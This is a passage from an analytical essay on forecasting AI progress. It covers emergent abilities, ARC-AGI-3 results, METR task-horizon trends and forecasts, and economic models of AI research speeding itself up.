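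The abilities in the table also appeared at scales about a hundredfold apart, which is not what one would expect if a single missing part produced them all. Results on an exam covering 57 subjects come closer to showing a general threshold. Three families of models did no better than guessing at around 10²² FLOP, and far better at 3 to 5 × 10²³. But those scales are more than thirtyfold apart, and the graph would look the same whether performance rose gradually or suddenly between them. The two PaLM models on either side of the word-meaning threshold also differed in compute by about a factor of ten, which is roughly the difference between chimpanzee and human brains under Davidson's simplest conversion.

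### All-or-nothing scoring

Wei and colleagues acknowledged that some of the jumps might come from the scoring. On six of the tasks, they checked how much probability the models gave to the right answer, and found that it rose even among small models whose scores were still near chance.

In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer and two colleagues at Stanford argued that the choice of scoring rule explained most of the reported sudden jumps. They found that over 92% of the emergent abilities claimed on BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, appeared under two scoring rules. One gives credit only if the whole answer matches exactly, and the other only if the model ranks the right option first in a multiple-choice question. When they instead counted how much of GPT-3's answer to a sum was wrong, its improvement looked gradual. They also deliberately produced apparent leaps in image-processing networks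 by choosing a strict enough scoring rule.

The mathematics is simple. If an answer has n parts and the model gets each one right with probability p, it gets the whole answer right with probability

P = pⁿ

Raising the chance of getting each step right from 90% to 99% raises success on a 50-step task from about 0.5% to about 60%. Shulman made the same point about chains of reasoning in 2021. How sudden the jump looks depends on how quickly per-step accuracy improves. Suppose, for illustration, that the error rate per step halves with each tenfold increase in compute.

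| Compute | Error per step | Success on 10 steps | Success on 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 35% | 0.5% |
| 10 | 5% | 60% | 8% |
| 100 | 2.5% | 78% | 28% |
| 1,000 | 1.25% | 88% | 53% |
| 10,000 | 0.6% | 94% | 73% |

The 50-step column rises steeply, but going from 0.5% to 60% still takes more than three orders of magnitude, or about three years at the recent growth rate of 10.7 times a year. Compounding can therefore make steady improvement look like a threshold if somebody tests only two or three sizes, but the change still takes years. The formula assumes that the model never corrects a mistake. If it learned to do so, its success on long tasks would rise much faster.

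Wei and colleagues objected to the scoring explanation because many of the jumps occurred on multiple-choice questions, where there is no long answer for errors to spoil. Schaeffer's second scoring rule partly answers this objection. If the right option's probability rises from 29% to 31% while a rival stays at 30%, the score goes from zero to one. But analysts still can't tell from this when the right option will overtake its rival. A smooth curve that they find afterward is much less reassuring than one they can use to predict which ability will appear next.

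*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still presents the scoring critique as the main challenge to emergence. In this critique, accuracy jumps while the underlying probabilities change smoothly. That settles a question about measurement, but the jump still matters in practice, because a sum with four of five digits right is no use to someone who needs the correct answer.

### Leaps that remain under smoother scores

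Ability itself could plausibly change suddenly. In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, a 2020 essay on GPT-3, Gwern suggested that a network first memorises pieces of its training data because that is easier than finding a rule. A network might memorise a useful share of the answers for adding two three-digit numbers, which can be paired in 810,000 ways, but five-digit numbers can be paired in 8.1 billion ways. Past some point, a general procedure for addition takes up less of the network than a list of memorised answers, and training favours the procedure. The network could then add numbers it had never seen.

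Later work provides some evidence that the leaps are real. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained copies of the same model that differed only in their random starting values. On some tasks, such as applying a learned rule to longer inputs, the copies split into a group that succeeded and a group that failed. The proportion that succeeded rose gradually with model size. The split also appeared under a continuous measure of error, so all-or-nothing scoring can't explain it.

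Suppose that 10% of copies succeed at the smallest size, and 30%, 60% and 90% at the next three sizes. Someone who trained a hundred copies at each size would see the average rise steadily, while someone who trained only one at each size might well see two failures followed by two successes and conclude that there was a threshold between them. Both would be describing their data correctly. Companies usually train one flagship model of a given size because each costs so much, so people may see a sudden jump even if the average rises steadily.

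This also applies to the hominin analogy, because human evolution happened only once and is therefore like a single copy of a model. Even if the chance of producing a technological species rose smoothly with brain size, a single lineage would either succeed or fail. We therefore can't infer from the suddenness of our own success whether there was a sharp threshold in what brains of a given size could do.

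Zhao and colleagues worked partly with artificial tasks, and it is unclear how often frontier models split in this way. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that continuous scores smooth out some jumps, but others remain as differences between training runs or as reorganisations inside the network. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports signs of sudden transitions in small models, which would mean that such transitions don't require enormous scale. None of this work has found a transition that made a model suddenly better at everything.

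### When a gradual gain becomes worth paying for

Usefulness can change abruptly even when ability improves gradually. For example, a person might charge $100 for a 50-step job, while running an AI and checking its result costs $20 per attempt. If each attempt succeeds with probability P, a correct result costs $20/P on average. At a 5% error rate per step, that is about $260, so nobody would use the AI. Halving the error rate to 2.5% lowers the cost to about $71, which gives every employer with this kind of job a reason to switch.

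Ngo had this sort of threshold in mind when he suggested that culture might be nearly worthless to an animal until its other abilities were good enough. But jobs differ in how long they are, how hard they are to check and how much harm a mistake does. With a 5% chance of error per step, the same AI already succeeds at 60% of ten-step jobs. Valuable jobs will become profitable to automate at different times, unless many of them happen to need about the same reliability.

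AI research went through a change of this kind. Wei and colleagues point out that GPT-3 overtook specialised systems on two question-answering tests, and PaLM did so on three arithmetic tests. The general models had improved smoothly and predictably with scale on these tests, but once they passed the specialised systems, researchers had much less reason to build a separate system for each task and quickly turned to general models.

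### A steady index and a sudden game score

According to Epoch AI's *Epoch impact report 2025*, the Epoch Capabilities Index combines scores from more than three dozen benchmarks into one scale, using at least four scores for each model. The scale is arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet set at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* found that the best models gained about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 afterwards. A later Epoch AI analysis, using data to 1 September 2026, dates the acceleration to September 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared. It puts the rate of improvement at 14 points a year for the frontier since then and 6 for models without reasoning training.

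New records have come in small steps. OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, beat the previous reasoning record by 6 points in December 2024. No later model in the data beat the record by more than 3.2 points, which is less than three months of progress at the current rate. The uncertainty on a typical score is about as large as these steps, so some may not be real differences.

The change in slope matters more than any single record. If the frontier had stayed on the slower trend, it would have reached about 144 in June 2026, when Claude Fable 5 reached 162. That gap of about 18 points is nearly as large as the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. A new way of training therefore had a large effect, but the effect built up over almost two years. The comparison is rough because Epoch classes every model released after February 2025 as a reasoning model, so nobody can observe how the slower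 trend would have continued.

An average over dozens of tests will also hide sudden gains that happen at different times. If forty abilities each appear overnight, one per month, their average rises almost in a straight line for more than three years. The index is therefore good evidence against sudden gains in every ability at once, but poor evidence against a sudden gain in one very important ability.

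ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the non-profit ARC Prize, consists of small games that come without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal by acting. People find the games fairly easy. When the benchmark launched in March 2026, every leading AI model scored below 1%. By early September, the best score was 62.7%.

| Model | Released in 2026 | ARC-AGI-3 score | Epoch's index |
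|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | April | 0.43% | 158.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | May | 1.5% | 157.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | 161.1 |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | 161.6 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | after the data end |

Alberto's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* gives the figures for GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8 and Sol, and ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the last figure. Between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, the game score rose twentyfold while the index rose by less than 4 points. General ability probably didn't change as suddenly as the game score did.

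The scoring formula is part of the explanation. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, the benchmark scores efficiency and squares the result. A model that finished every level with ten times as many moves as a person would get 1%, while one that needed 1.25 times as many would get 64%. An eightfold gain in efficiency can therefore raise the score sixty-four-fold. But the formula doesn't explain everything, because Opus 5 also solved five games that no earlier model had solved.

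The harness, the software that passes the state of the game to the model and returns the model's moves, matters just as much. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that in OpenAI's own test, Sol went from 7.8% to 38.3% when the company changed two settings. One let the model keep its reasoning from one move to the next, and the other summarised old material instead of cutting it off. In ARC Prize's later tests, Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness, which keeps only the notes a model selects to carry forward, and 99.9% with one that preserves its reasoning.

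Sol's improvement was a large jump in capability, with no change to the model's parameters. It resembles Pope's explanation of human success, in which the brain stayed much the same but people stopped losing what they had learned. The resemblance is limited because Sol kept its reasoning only for the length of a game and passed nothing on to later models.

Practice is another possible cause, because Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format of the games had become public. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* describes a private set of similar puzzles, called Witness, on which Opus 5 improved much less over Opus 4.8 and only tied with two other models. It stated the hidden rules of a puzzle with familiar mechanics before its first move, but did worse than Opus 4.8 on one that combined rules in a less familiar way. ARC Prize attributes the result to stronger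 reasoning, and noticed Opus 5 translating puzzles into algebra, which no model had done in its tests before. Both explanations could be true, but the Witness results make it risky to treat a score of 30% as a sudden arrival of general problem-solving.

Even so, the episode should worry anyone who relies on smooth averages to warn them of new abilities. In March it was reasonable to say that AI was hopeless at unfamiliar games. Less than six months later that was no longer true, and Epoch's index had given little sign of which weakness would disappear next.

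### Brain size as an argument for scaling

Meanwhile, Gwern's essay used evidence from human evolution to argue for building bigger networks. It claimed that powerful networks are just weak ones scaled up, much as human brains look like scaled-up primate brains, so no new design is needed. Yudkowsky had used the same resemblance to argue that a small change to a design can have enormous effects.

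Gwern's main evidence was GPT-3. It had 117 times as many parameters as GPT-2, and its prediction error fell roughly as much as the scaling laws predicted. Yet it could learn new tasks from a few examples in its prompt, which nobody had forecast from those laws. Gwern wrote that the error had halved, but he seems to have mixed units, using bits for GPT-2 and natural logarithms for GPT-3. In the same units, the error fell by about a quarter. If anything, this helps his argument, because the new ability came with an even smaller drop in error than he thought.

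Gwern explained such effects by the rarity of difficult cases. A model that always picks the right pronoun, "he" or "she", predicts text better than one that guesses, but by less than 0.02 bits per character. Mistakes in logic or about who is still alive add even less to a model's average error, so that average hardly changes when the model stops making them. He thought this might also be why humans have brains that use so much energy, when chimpanzees manage most daily activities with much smaller ones. A bigger brain would help with the few unusual decisions on which a life depends.

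This is an attractive way to reconcile smooth curves with large practical differences, but the passage about chimpanzees is speculation. In *larger language models may disappoint you*, the blogger Nostalgebraist replied that the practical case for more scaling depended entirely on GPT-3 being smarter than GPT-2. A proof that perfect prediction requires intelligence doesn't show how close an affordable model can get. Later models have removed much of that doubt, and this evidence doesn't depend on facts about primate brains.

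In December 2024, OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever predicted at NeurIPS, a large AI conference, that pre-training, the stage in which models learn from huge collections of text, would end because the supply of text is limited. Clark (2024) recounts that Sutskever called data the fossil fuel of AI and named agents, synthetic data and o1 as attempts to move forward. Sutskever then showed a plot of body size against brain size in mammals, on which hominins follow a steeper line than other mammals.

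A straight line on such a plot, where both axes are logarithmic, means that

brain mass = a × (body mass)ᵇ

with b as the slope. If b is 0.75, an animal twice as heavy has a brain about 1.7 times as large. If b is 1.5, its brain is about 2.8 times as large. *An observation on self-play* draws the lesson that nature has more than one scaling law and that AI researchers have found only the first of theirs.

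The plot supports the modest claim that a regular relationship in one group need not hold for its descendants. Hominins aren't the only example, since the slope also changes at other major transitions in mammal evolution. But the plot can't show that AI will move to a steeper line. A language model has no body mass, so nothing in AI corresponds to the horizontal axis, and the talk gave no reason to think that a particular new method would cause a change like the one seen in hominins.

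The plot also does not measure intelligence. It does not show what any of these animals could do, how long the change took, or whether ability rose in proportion to brain size.

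## METR's task horizons and forecasts from measured trends

Since 2025, many forecasters have answered Yudkowsky's question about the vertical axis with the time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. METR, the research group whose engineering tests Crox used, takes the measurements. It chose to measure length because AI agents seemed to have more trouble stringing actions together than carrying out single steps, as METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) explains. (The time horizon is unrelated to Cotra's "effective horizon".)

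### How METR measures a horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, used 170 tasks. The shortest, such as picking out which of four files is a script, take a software developer a few seconds, and the longest take up to 30 hours. One 56-minute task is to work out from examples the rules for converting data from one format to another, then write a program that does the conversion.

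Professionals with about five years' experience attempted most of the tasks while METR timed them, for a total of 2,529 hours. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person needs an hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long. Each AI then attempts each task about eight times, and a program marks every attempt as a success or a failure. METR fits a curve to the results:

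p = σ(β × (log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the length of the task, and β is how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and p is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon.

Kwa and colleagues found that horizons at 80% success were four to six times shorter than those at 50%. If a model has a 50% horizon of 16 hours and an 80% horizon a fifth as long, or 3.2 hours, the curve gives it a 65% chance of completing an eight-hour task, 36% for a 32-hour task and 12% for a 160-hour task. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) points out that none of these figures measure how long the AI itself can work unattended.

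The calculation measures tasks by how long people take to complete them. It uses no biological quantities and does not depend on any knowledge of brains or how they evolved.

### Doubling times and the ceiling

GPT-2 had a task horizon of two seconds in 2019, and OpenAI's o3 had one of 110 minutes in 2025. The models between them lie close to a straight line on a graph with a logarithmic vertical axis. METR (2026) repeated the analysis in January with 228 tasks.

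| Period and task set | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to early 2025, original paper | 207 days | 3.4× |
| Since 2019, January 2026 update | 196 days | 3.6× |
| Since 2023, January 2026 update | 131 days | 7× |
| Since 2024, January 2026 update | 89 days | 17× |

The original doubling time of 207 days had a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. The 89-day figure is less certain because it covers few models and depends on the choice of tasks. With the old tasks, METR got 109 days for the same period. The new tasks lowered its time horizon estimate for one version of GPT-4 by 57% and raised its estimate for GPT-5 by 55%, which made the trend steeper. Later measurements gave a doubling time of about four months, which is eightfold growth per year.

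METR soon began to run out of difficult tasks. To find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, it needs tasks of about that length that the model often fails. The January set had only 31 tasks of eight hours or more. METR had timed people on just five of those, and the lengths of the other 26 are estimates.

In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), Cotra, who now works at METR, reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In January she had predicted that the best model at the end of the year would have a horizon of 24 hours, but by March she thought that prediction was much too conservative. METR leaves models with horizons above 16 hours out of its fitted trend, and it stopped adding to the original graph after Claude Mythos in May.

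On 20 November METR published Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), an update with much longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities are still improving exponentially, but the models do worse when a task calls for judgement. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the evaluations useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Because each evaluation was counted only as useful or not, the result doesn't show how close any of them came to being useful.

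### Turning the trend into a date

The best-known forecast to use the trend is AI 2027, a scenario published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo. The group writes in *Beyond The Last Horizon* that "a nice straight line is a great place for a forecast to start."

Lifland and Jurkovic's *Timelines Forecast* (2025) estimated when a company would have a "superhuman coder". This is an AI that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can do, 30 times faster, and that needs only 5% of the company's compute to run 30 copies for each human research engineer. One of the paper's two methods extends METR's trend. It starts from an 80% horizon of 15 minutes in March 2025 and uses a doubling time of 4.5 months, a compromise between the long-run trend and faster recent ones.

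The method also requires a threshold, the horizon length at which the forecast ends, and METR's data don't supply one. Jurkovic's median estimate was 1.5 working months, or about 250 hours, while Lifland's was ten working years, or 20,000 hours. Lifland thought a six-month horizon on real work would be enough, but he set a much longer one for METR's tasks because they are tidier than real work. His 80% interval ran from one month to 1,200 years. If the horizon doubled every 4.5 months, it would take more than five years to grow from the bottom of that interval to the top.

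| | Jurkovic: 250 hours | Lifland: 20,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Doublings from 15 minutes | 10 | 16.3 |
| Time at a constant 4.5 months each | 45 months | 73 months |
| Time if each doubling takes 10% less than the last | 29 months | 37 months |

With a constant doubling time, Jurkovic's requirement is met at the end of 2028 and Lifland's in spring 2031. With accelerating doublings, the dates are August 2027 and spring 2028. The full simulation also accounted for AI's help with research, making the coder cheap and fast, and companies having better models than the public. Both forecasters got a median of 2027 from it.

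Lifland revised the method a month later, mainly to better account for diminishing returns in software research, and his median moved from August 2027 to February 2029. Even in April, his overall median was 2030 and Jurkovic's was 2028 after they considered factors outside the models. The year in the scenario's title is therefore closer to the one they thought most likely than to their medians.

The forecast dates have since moved in both directions. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (December 2025) put full automation of coding three to five years later than the earlier models, largely because it assumed less help from AI along the way. In 2026 Kokotajlo cut the task horizon he requires for an automated coder from three years to one. This removes 1.6 doublings, or about six months if each doubling takes four months. The change rests on a judgement about coding jobs that METR's graph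 can't confirm.

Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that by November Kokotajlo thought an intelligence explosion would happen "in 2027 after all". In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz disagreed with the group's latest update and put the chance of AI fully automating AI research in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. Both were reacting to a METR report on how much AI had sped up research at Anthropic, so the newest dates don't depend only on the horizon trend.

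### Whether doublings get easier

The difference between constant and accelerating doublings grows with the length of the extrapolation. A working year is 2,000 hours, which is seven doublings from 16 hours. If the first doubling takes four months and each one after it takes 10% less time than the last, n doublings take

4 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) / 0.1 months

| Horizon, starting from 16 hours | Constant four months | Each doubling 10% shorter |
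|---|---|---|
| One working month (167 hours) | 14 months | 12 months |
| One working year (2,000 hours) | 28 months | 21 months |
| Three working years (6,000 hours) | 34 months | 24 months |
| Ten working years (20,000 hours) | 41 months | 26 months |
| Infinite | never | 40 months |

The horizon becomes infinite at 40 months because the doublings shorten enough for infinitely many to fit into that time. If growth accelerates like this, the choice of threshold matters much less. Lowering it from three years to one, as Kokotajlo did, brings the forecast date forward by only three months.

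Lifland gave a 45% chance, and Jurkovic 40%, that horizons would grow faster than exponentially even without AI speeding up research. One reason was that horizons had grown faster since 2024, though they had few data points, and a burst of training on long tasks could explain the change. They also argued that long-horizon reasoning generalises easily from shorter tasks to longer ones, and that for people, going from one-month to two-month tasks seems to take less additional skill than going from one-day to two-day tasks.

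This argument does appeal to general skills that humans apply to tasks of any length. Somebody who has managed a one-month project has already had to plan, track progress and recover from mistakes, and a two-month project requires few new skills. Yudkowsky had also argued that human reasoning carries over to unfamiliar tasks, but Lifland and Jurkovic relied on how people work today, not on how humans came to differ from chimpanzees. They also doubted that the comparison with humans would hold for AI, which had so far relied more on knowledge than on general reasoning.

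The group also argues, more abstractly, that if an AI will eventually outperform humans at tasks of every length, its horizon must at some point become infinite, which exponential growth never achieves. (Kwa and colleagues likewise allow that an artificial general intelligence could "technically have an infinite time horizon.") A reader of the AI Futures Project blog replied that such an AI only needs a longer horizon than one person could manage in a lifetime. If a career is 45 years of 2,000 hours, that is 90,000 hours, which a horizon of 16 hours would reach in about 50 months by doubling at a constant rate. The reader is right that an AI could exceed any one person without an infinite horizon, but large software projects take teams of people far more than one career's worth of work.

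Toby Ord's *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) suggests modelling an agent as having the same chance of making a fatal mistake in every hour's worth of work. The agent's success rate then halves each time the task grows by a fixed length, and doubling its horizon means halving its rate of fatal mistakes. For the horizon to become infinite, that rate would have to fall to zero, which might happen if the agent could catch and repair every mistake. There are signs that agents are getting better at this. In the failed attempts that Kwa and colleagues read, an older GPT-4 model had kept repeating an action that didn't work in 12 cases out of 31, and o1 in only 2 out of 32.

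However, the 10% formula has the odd consequence that, with a first doubling of 4.5 months, the horizon becomes infinite after 45 months wherever it starts. Beginning at 15 milliseconds instead of 15 minutes would delay Lifland's ten-year horizon by less than seven months. He replied that acceleration is less plausible at short horizons, and in his revision he made its probability rise as horizons grow. That is reasonable, but it means the model relies on an untested assumption that the trend will accelerate somewhere beyond the data.

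*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), by the Berkeley statisticians Drew Nguyen and William Fithian, provides some evidence on whether doublings get easier as tasks get longer. It estimates how hard each of METR's tasks is for AI and compares that with how long the task takes people. Difficulty hardly changes between two and 30 minutes, and elsewhere it rises roughly in line with the logarithm of human time. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. If doublings got easier for long tasks, the line plotting difficulty against the logarithm of human time should start to flatten at the long end. It doesn't yet, but METR's set contains few tasks longer than a day and none as long as a month.

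Horizons kept growing quickly beyond the easy stretch, which might also have exaggerated recent progress because GPT-4 started near the bottom of it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was already past that stretch in February 2025, with a horizon of 60 minutes, and Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours a year later. That is a doubling every 3.3 months, or every two to five months given the uncertainty about Opus 4.6's horizon. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential growth.

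Lewis (2026) goes further in *General capability*, arguing that AI capability has no scale on which equal steps mean equal improvements. If so, calling growth "exponential" or "faster than exponential" describes the unit METR chose as much as the AI. This objection is fair, but it matters less for forecasts of when AI will complete year-long projects, because those forecasts are about which tasks AI can do.

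### Tidy tasks and real work

All the tasks in METR's original graph are scored by programs, and such tasks are also the easiest to train models on. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* criticizes people for sharing the graph as if it showed that AI was about to replace much of the knowledge workforce, when it covers software tasks. Kwa and colleagues had scored their longer tasks on 16 kinds of messiness, such as whether the situation changes while the agent is working. Among tasks of equal length, models did worse on the messier ones, but they were improving about as fast on messier tasks as on less messy ones.

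METR also tested AI on a few real fixes to its own code. Contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code, and AI performed about as well as the contractors' times predicted. A horizon of 16 hours, measured by how long an outsider takes, might therefore be one to three hours for someone who knows the project.

A constant error of this kind delays a forecast without changing its slope. If METR's horizons were ten times too long for real work, horizons that doubled every four months would make up the difference in a little over 13 months. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the error is much larger and growing. Using data that Google and OpenAI released on their own research, he estimates an 80% horizon of nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. These are 41 and 33 times shorter, respectively, than estimates based on METR's trend.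 He also finds that OpenAI's horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the trend implies.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives success rates for two ranges of task length. The horizons in the last two rows follow from these rates if METR's curve passes through both at the geometric midpoints of their ranges.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
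| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 50% horizon doubles about every five months, close to METR's trend, while the 80% horizon barely changes. Naam and his opponents could both find support in these figures. The calculation is rough, because two points aren't enough to test the shape of a curve and the 80% values lie well outside the measured range. OpenAI's researchers may also have given their agents harder work as the year went on.

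An agent's success depends on the kind of task as well as its length. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code for running models. An agent that fails even short tasks of some kinds will have a low 80% horizon, however well it handles long tasks of other kinds.

Lifland and Jurkovic's method uses the 80% horizon, so the slow row applies to their date. Lifland requires six months of real work, which is still nearly 12 doublings from 16 minutes.

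## Models of AI research that speeds itself up

Extending a horizon trend assumes that its causes will continue at the same pace. That pace could change if AI takes over the research that improves AI, and the case for a fast takeoff now depends mostly on this possibility. I. J. Good made the argument in 1965, but recent authors have tried to quantify it.

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, consider the simplest case, in which AI does all the research, the stock of chips stays fixed, and progress comes only from better algorithms, training methods and data. Better software then lets the same chips run more or better AI researchers. They stress that this process doesn't require a sudden jump in ability. Earlier arguments used the comparison with hominin evolution to predict such a jump, whereas this one relies on ordinary improvements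 that arrive faster and faster.

Training a model takes far more computation than running one copy of it, so a company that finishes training can use the same chips to run a huge number of copies at once. Eth and Davidson estimated that the chips used to train a frontier model of early 2025 could run hundreds of thousands of copies, each writing about ten words a second, and that within a few years the number would be in the millions. The first copies able to do research might be slow. If each needs thousands of seconds to match one second of expert thought, ten million copies would do the work of only a few thousand experts. But the time needed should fall quickly, and Eth and Davidson guessed that the extra labour might cut the doubling time of software efficiency from about six months to one or two.

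### Whether each doubling comes sooner than the last

After that, the workforce has to grow faster than the difficulty of the work. Eth and Davidson illustrate this with a single AI that writes one research paper a month. Two papers are enough to double efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two AIs. If the next doubling takes six papers, two AIs need three months, and if the one after that takes 18, four AIs need four and a half months, so progress slows. If the second doubling takes only three papers, two AIs finish it in a month and a half, and if every later doubling also takes three quarters as long as the one before, infinitely many doublings fit into eight months. Progress speeds up if the number of papers needed rises by less than a factor of two with each doubling, and slows down if it rises by more.

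Economists who study innovation write the same idea as

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × R^λ

where A is software quality and R is research effort. A higher β means that ideas get harder to find more quickly. λ measures how much extra effort helps, and it is below 1 if researchers duplicate each other's work. Once AI does all the research on fixed chips, R grows in proportion to A. The growth rate of A is then proportional to A^(λ−β), and each doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the last. Growth accelerates if

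r = λ/β > 1

Small differences in λ have large consequences. Suppose the first doubling takes a month.

| | λ = 0.6, β = 0.5 | λ = 0.4, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| r | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| Each doubling, compared with the last | about 7% shorter | about 7% longer |
| Doublings in the first year | about 23 | about 9 |
| Improvement over that year | roughly 10 million times | roughly 500 times |
| Time until the formula gives infinity | 15 months | never |

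The right-hand column shows a fizzle, but its 500-fold improvement in a year would still be far faster than anything so far. Eth and Davidson's example of a fizzle is milder. With r at 0.7 and no duplicated effort (λ = 1), the first doubling takes 30 days and the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100. This is about a thirtyfold improvement in ten months, perhaps comparable to what AI gains today from software, chips and spending combined. With r at 3, the four doublings after the first take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days.

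Christiano's 2021 sketch, in which doublings take a year, then six months, then three, is steeper than any of these. A software-only model could match it only if β were zero or negative, meaning that ideas never got harder to find. Christiano wasn't relying on software alone, but his sketch shows how much of the older intuition about feedback ignored diminishing returns.

### Estimating r from the history of software

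r is the number of times software doubles when the total research ever done on it doubles. It can be estimated from the work of human researchers, long before AI replaces them. Eth and Davidson took most of their figures from Epoch AI, which measured effort by the number of researchers in a field.

| Field | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Image recognition | 1.4 (0.8 to 2.4) |
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
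| Reinforcement learning, data needed | 1.6 |
| Solvers for logic problems | 3.5 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 |
| Algorithms in general | about 4 |

The estimate in the last row is the weakest because it divides a median improvement of 28% a year across many kinds of algorithm by growth of about 7% a year in the number of American programmers and computer science graduates, most of whom never worked on those algorithms. Eth and Davidson advise treating it very skeptically.

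They then adjusted the estimates upwards. Methods applied after training, such as fine-tuning, multiply the gains from better training, which might raise r by up to a factor of two. The data also measure how efficiently AI does things it could already do and mostly miss its new abilities, which might raise r by another factor of two. These adjustments gave a range of 1 to 4. Finally, they lowered the range to between 0.5 and 2 because the historical gains came while researchers had growing amounts of computing power.

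These adjustments determine the predicted outcome. Eth and Davidson consider image recognition the most relevant field in the table, and its central estimate is 1.4. Halving that to account for fixed hardware gives 0.7, which implies a fizzle. Also doubling it to account for the neglected improvements brings it back to 1.4, which implies an explosion. Both adjustments are guesses, so one can conclude only that r might well be above or below 1.

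The estimates of r come from records of software performance and counts of researchers, not from evidence about brains or evolution. Someone who rejects every comparison with apes can therefore accept them unchanged.

### Experiments need chips

Millions of AI researchers on a fixed stock of chips would have to share them for experiments. Economists often describe such a situation with a formula like

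output = (½L^ρ + ½K^ρ)^(1/ρ)

where L is labour, K is computing power for experiments, and a negative ρ means that neither can fully replace the other. Suppose K stays at 1 while L grows from 1 to 1,000. If ρ is −1, output barely doubles, however many researchers the company adds. If ρ is −0.2, output grows tenfold and could in principle reach 32 times its starting level.

Nobody knows the right value. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) report in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that two of their co-authors, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, tried to infer it from how AI companies responded to changes in relative prices, but the results were inconclusive. A company could find out by randomly giving some teams more people and others more compute, but this would be expensive. It would be cheaper to ask managers how much faster they would go with twice the researchers, twice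 the compute, or both.

Eth and Davidson suggest several ways around the compute shortage. Better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more experiments. Researchers can use small experiments to predict the results of large ones, as OpenAI's predictions of GPT-4's performance suggest. A very large AI workforce could catch bugs before an experiment runs, stop it once the answer is clear, and focus on improvements that need little compute, such as better prompts or better software around the model.

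The way AI companies use compute suggests that experiments are hard to do without. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used 90% of its research compute in 2024 for experiments and only 10% for final training runs. But OpenAI's researchers were human, and a company with cheap AI researchers and scarce chips would presumably economise on chips.

The argument from small experiments also has a more specific weakness. Hans Gundlach and colleagues estimated in 2025 that algorithms for the first stage of training improved by a factor of 1.5 a year for small models and 2.5 a year at the frontier. Many of the best ideas, in other words, pay off mainly at large scale. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme version:

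C = min(A, T) × T

Here C is capability, A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. If A and T are both 100, C is 10,000, and making the algorithms a hundred times better doesn't raise C until the company gets more chips. Schneider-Joseph had noticed the same pattern in the transformer. The extreme formula is surely wrong, since small models improve too. But if even part of it holds, the historical record overstates what software can do alone, and a fixed supply of chips would lower r by more than experiments that need less compute could raise it.

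### The wait for a new model

Frontier training runs take months. If every improvement had to wait for one, the doublings every few days in Eth and Davidson's examples could not happen. They reply that training would get shorter. A thirtyfold gain in efficiency could cut a run to a third of its length and still give the model ten times as much effective compute. Developers could also improve some parts of a system without retraining it.

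The trade-off that limits the length of training runs today supports these models. If algorithms improved eight times as fast as their recent rate of tripling each year, and chips stayed fixed, the best training run would last about six weeks.

Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, argues that the generation time, which is the time it takes to go once round the feedback loop, matters more than recent models assume. He shows that growth can't reach infinity at a finite date unless the generation time rapidly falls towards zero. He also describes a neglected kind of growth that is faster than exponential but stays finite at every date.

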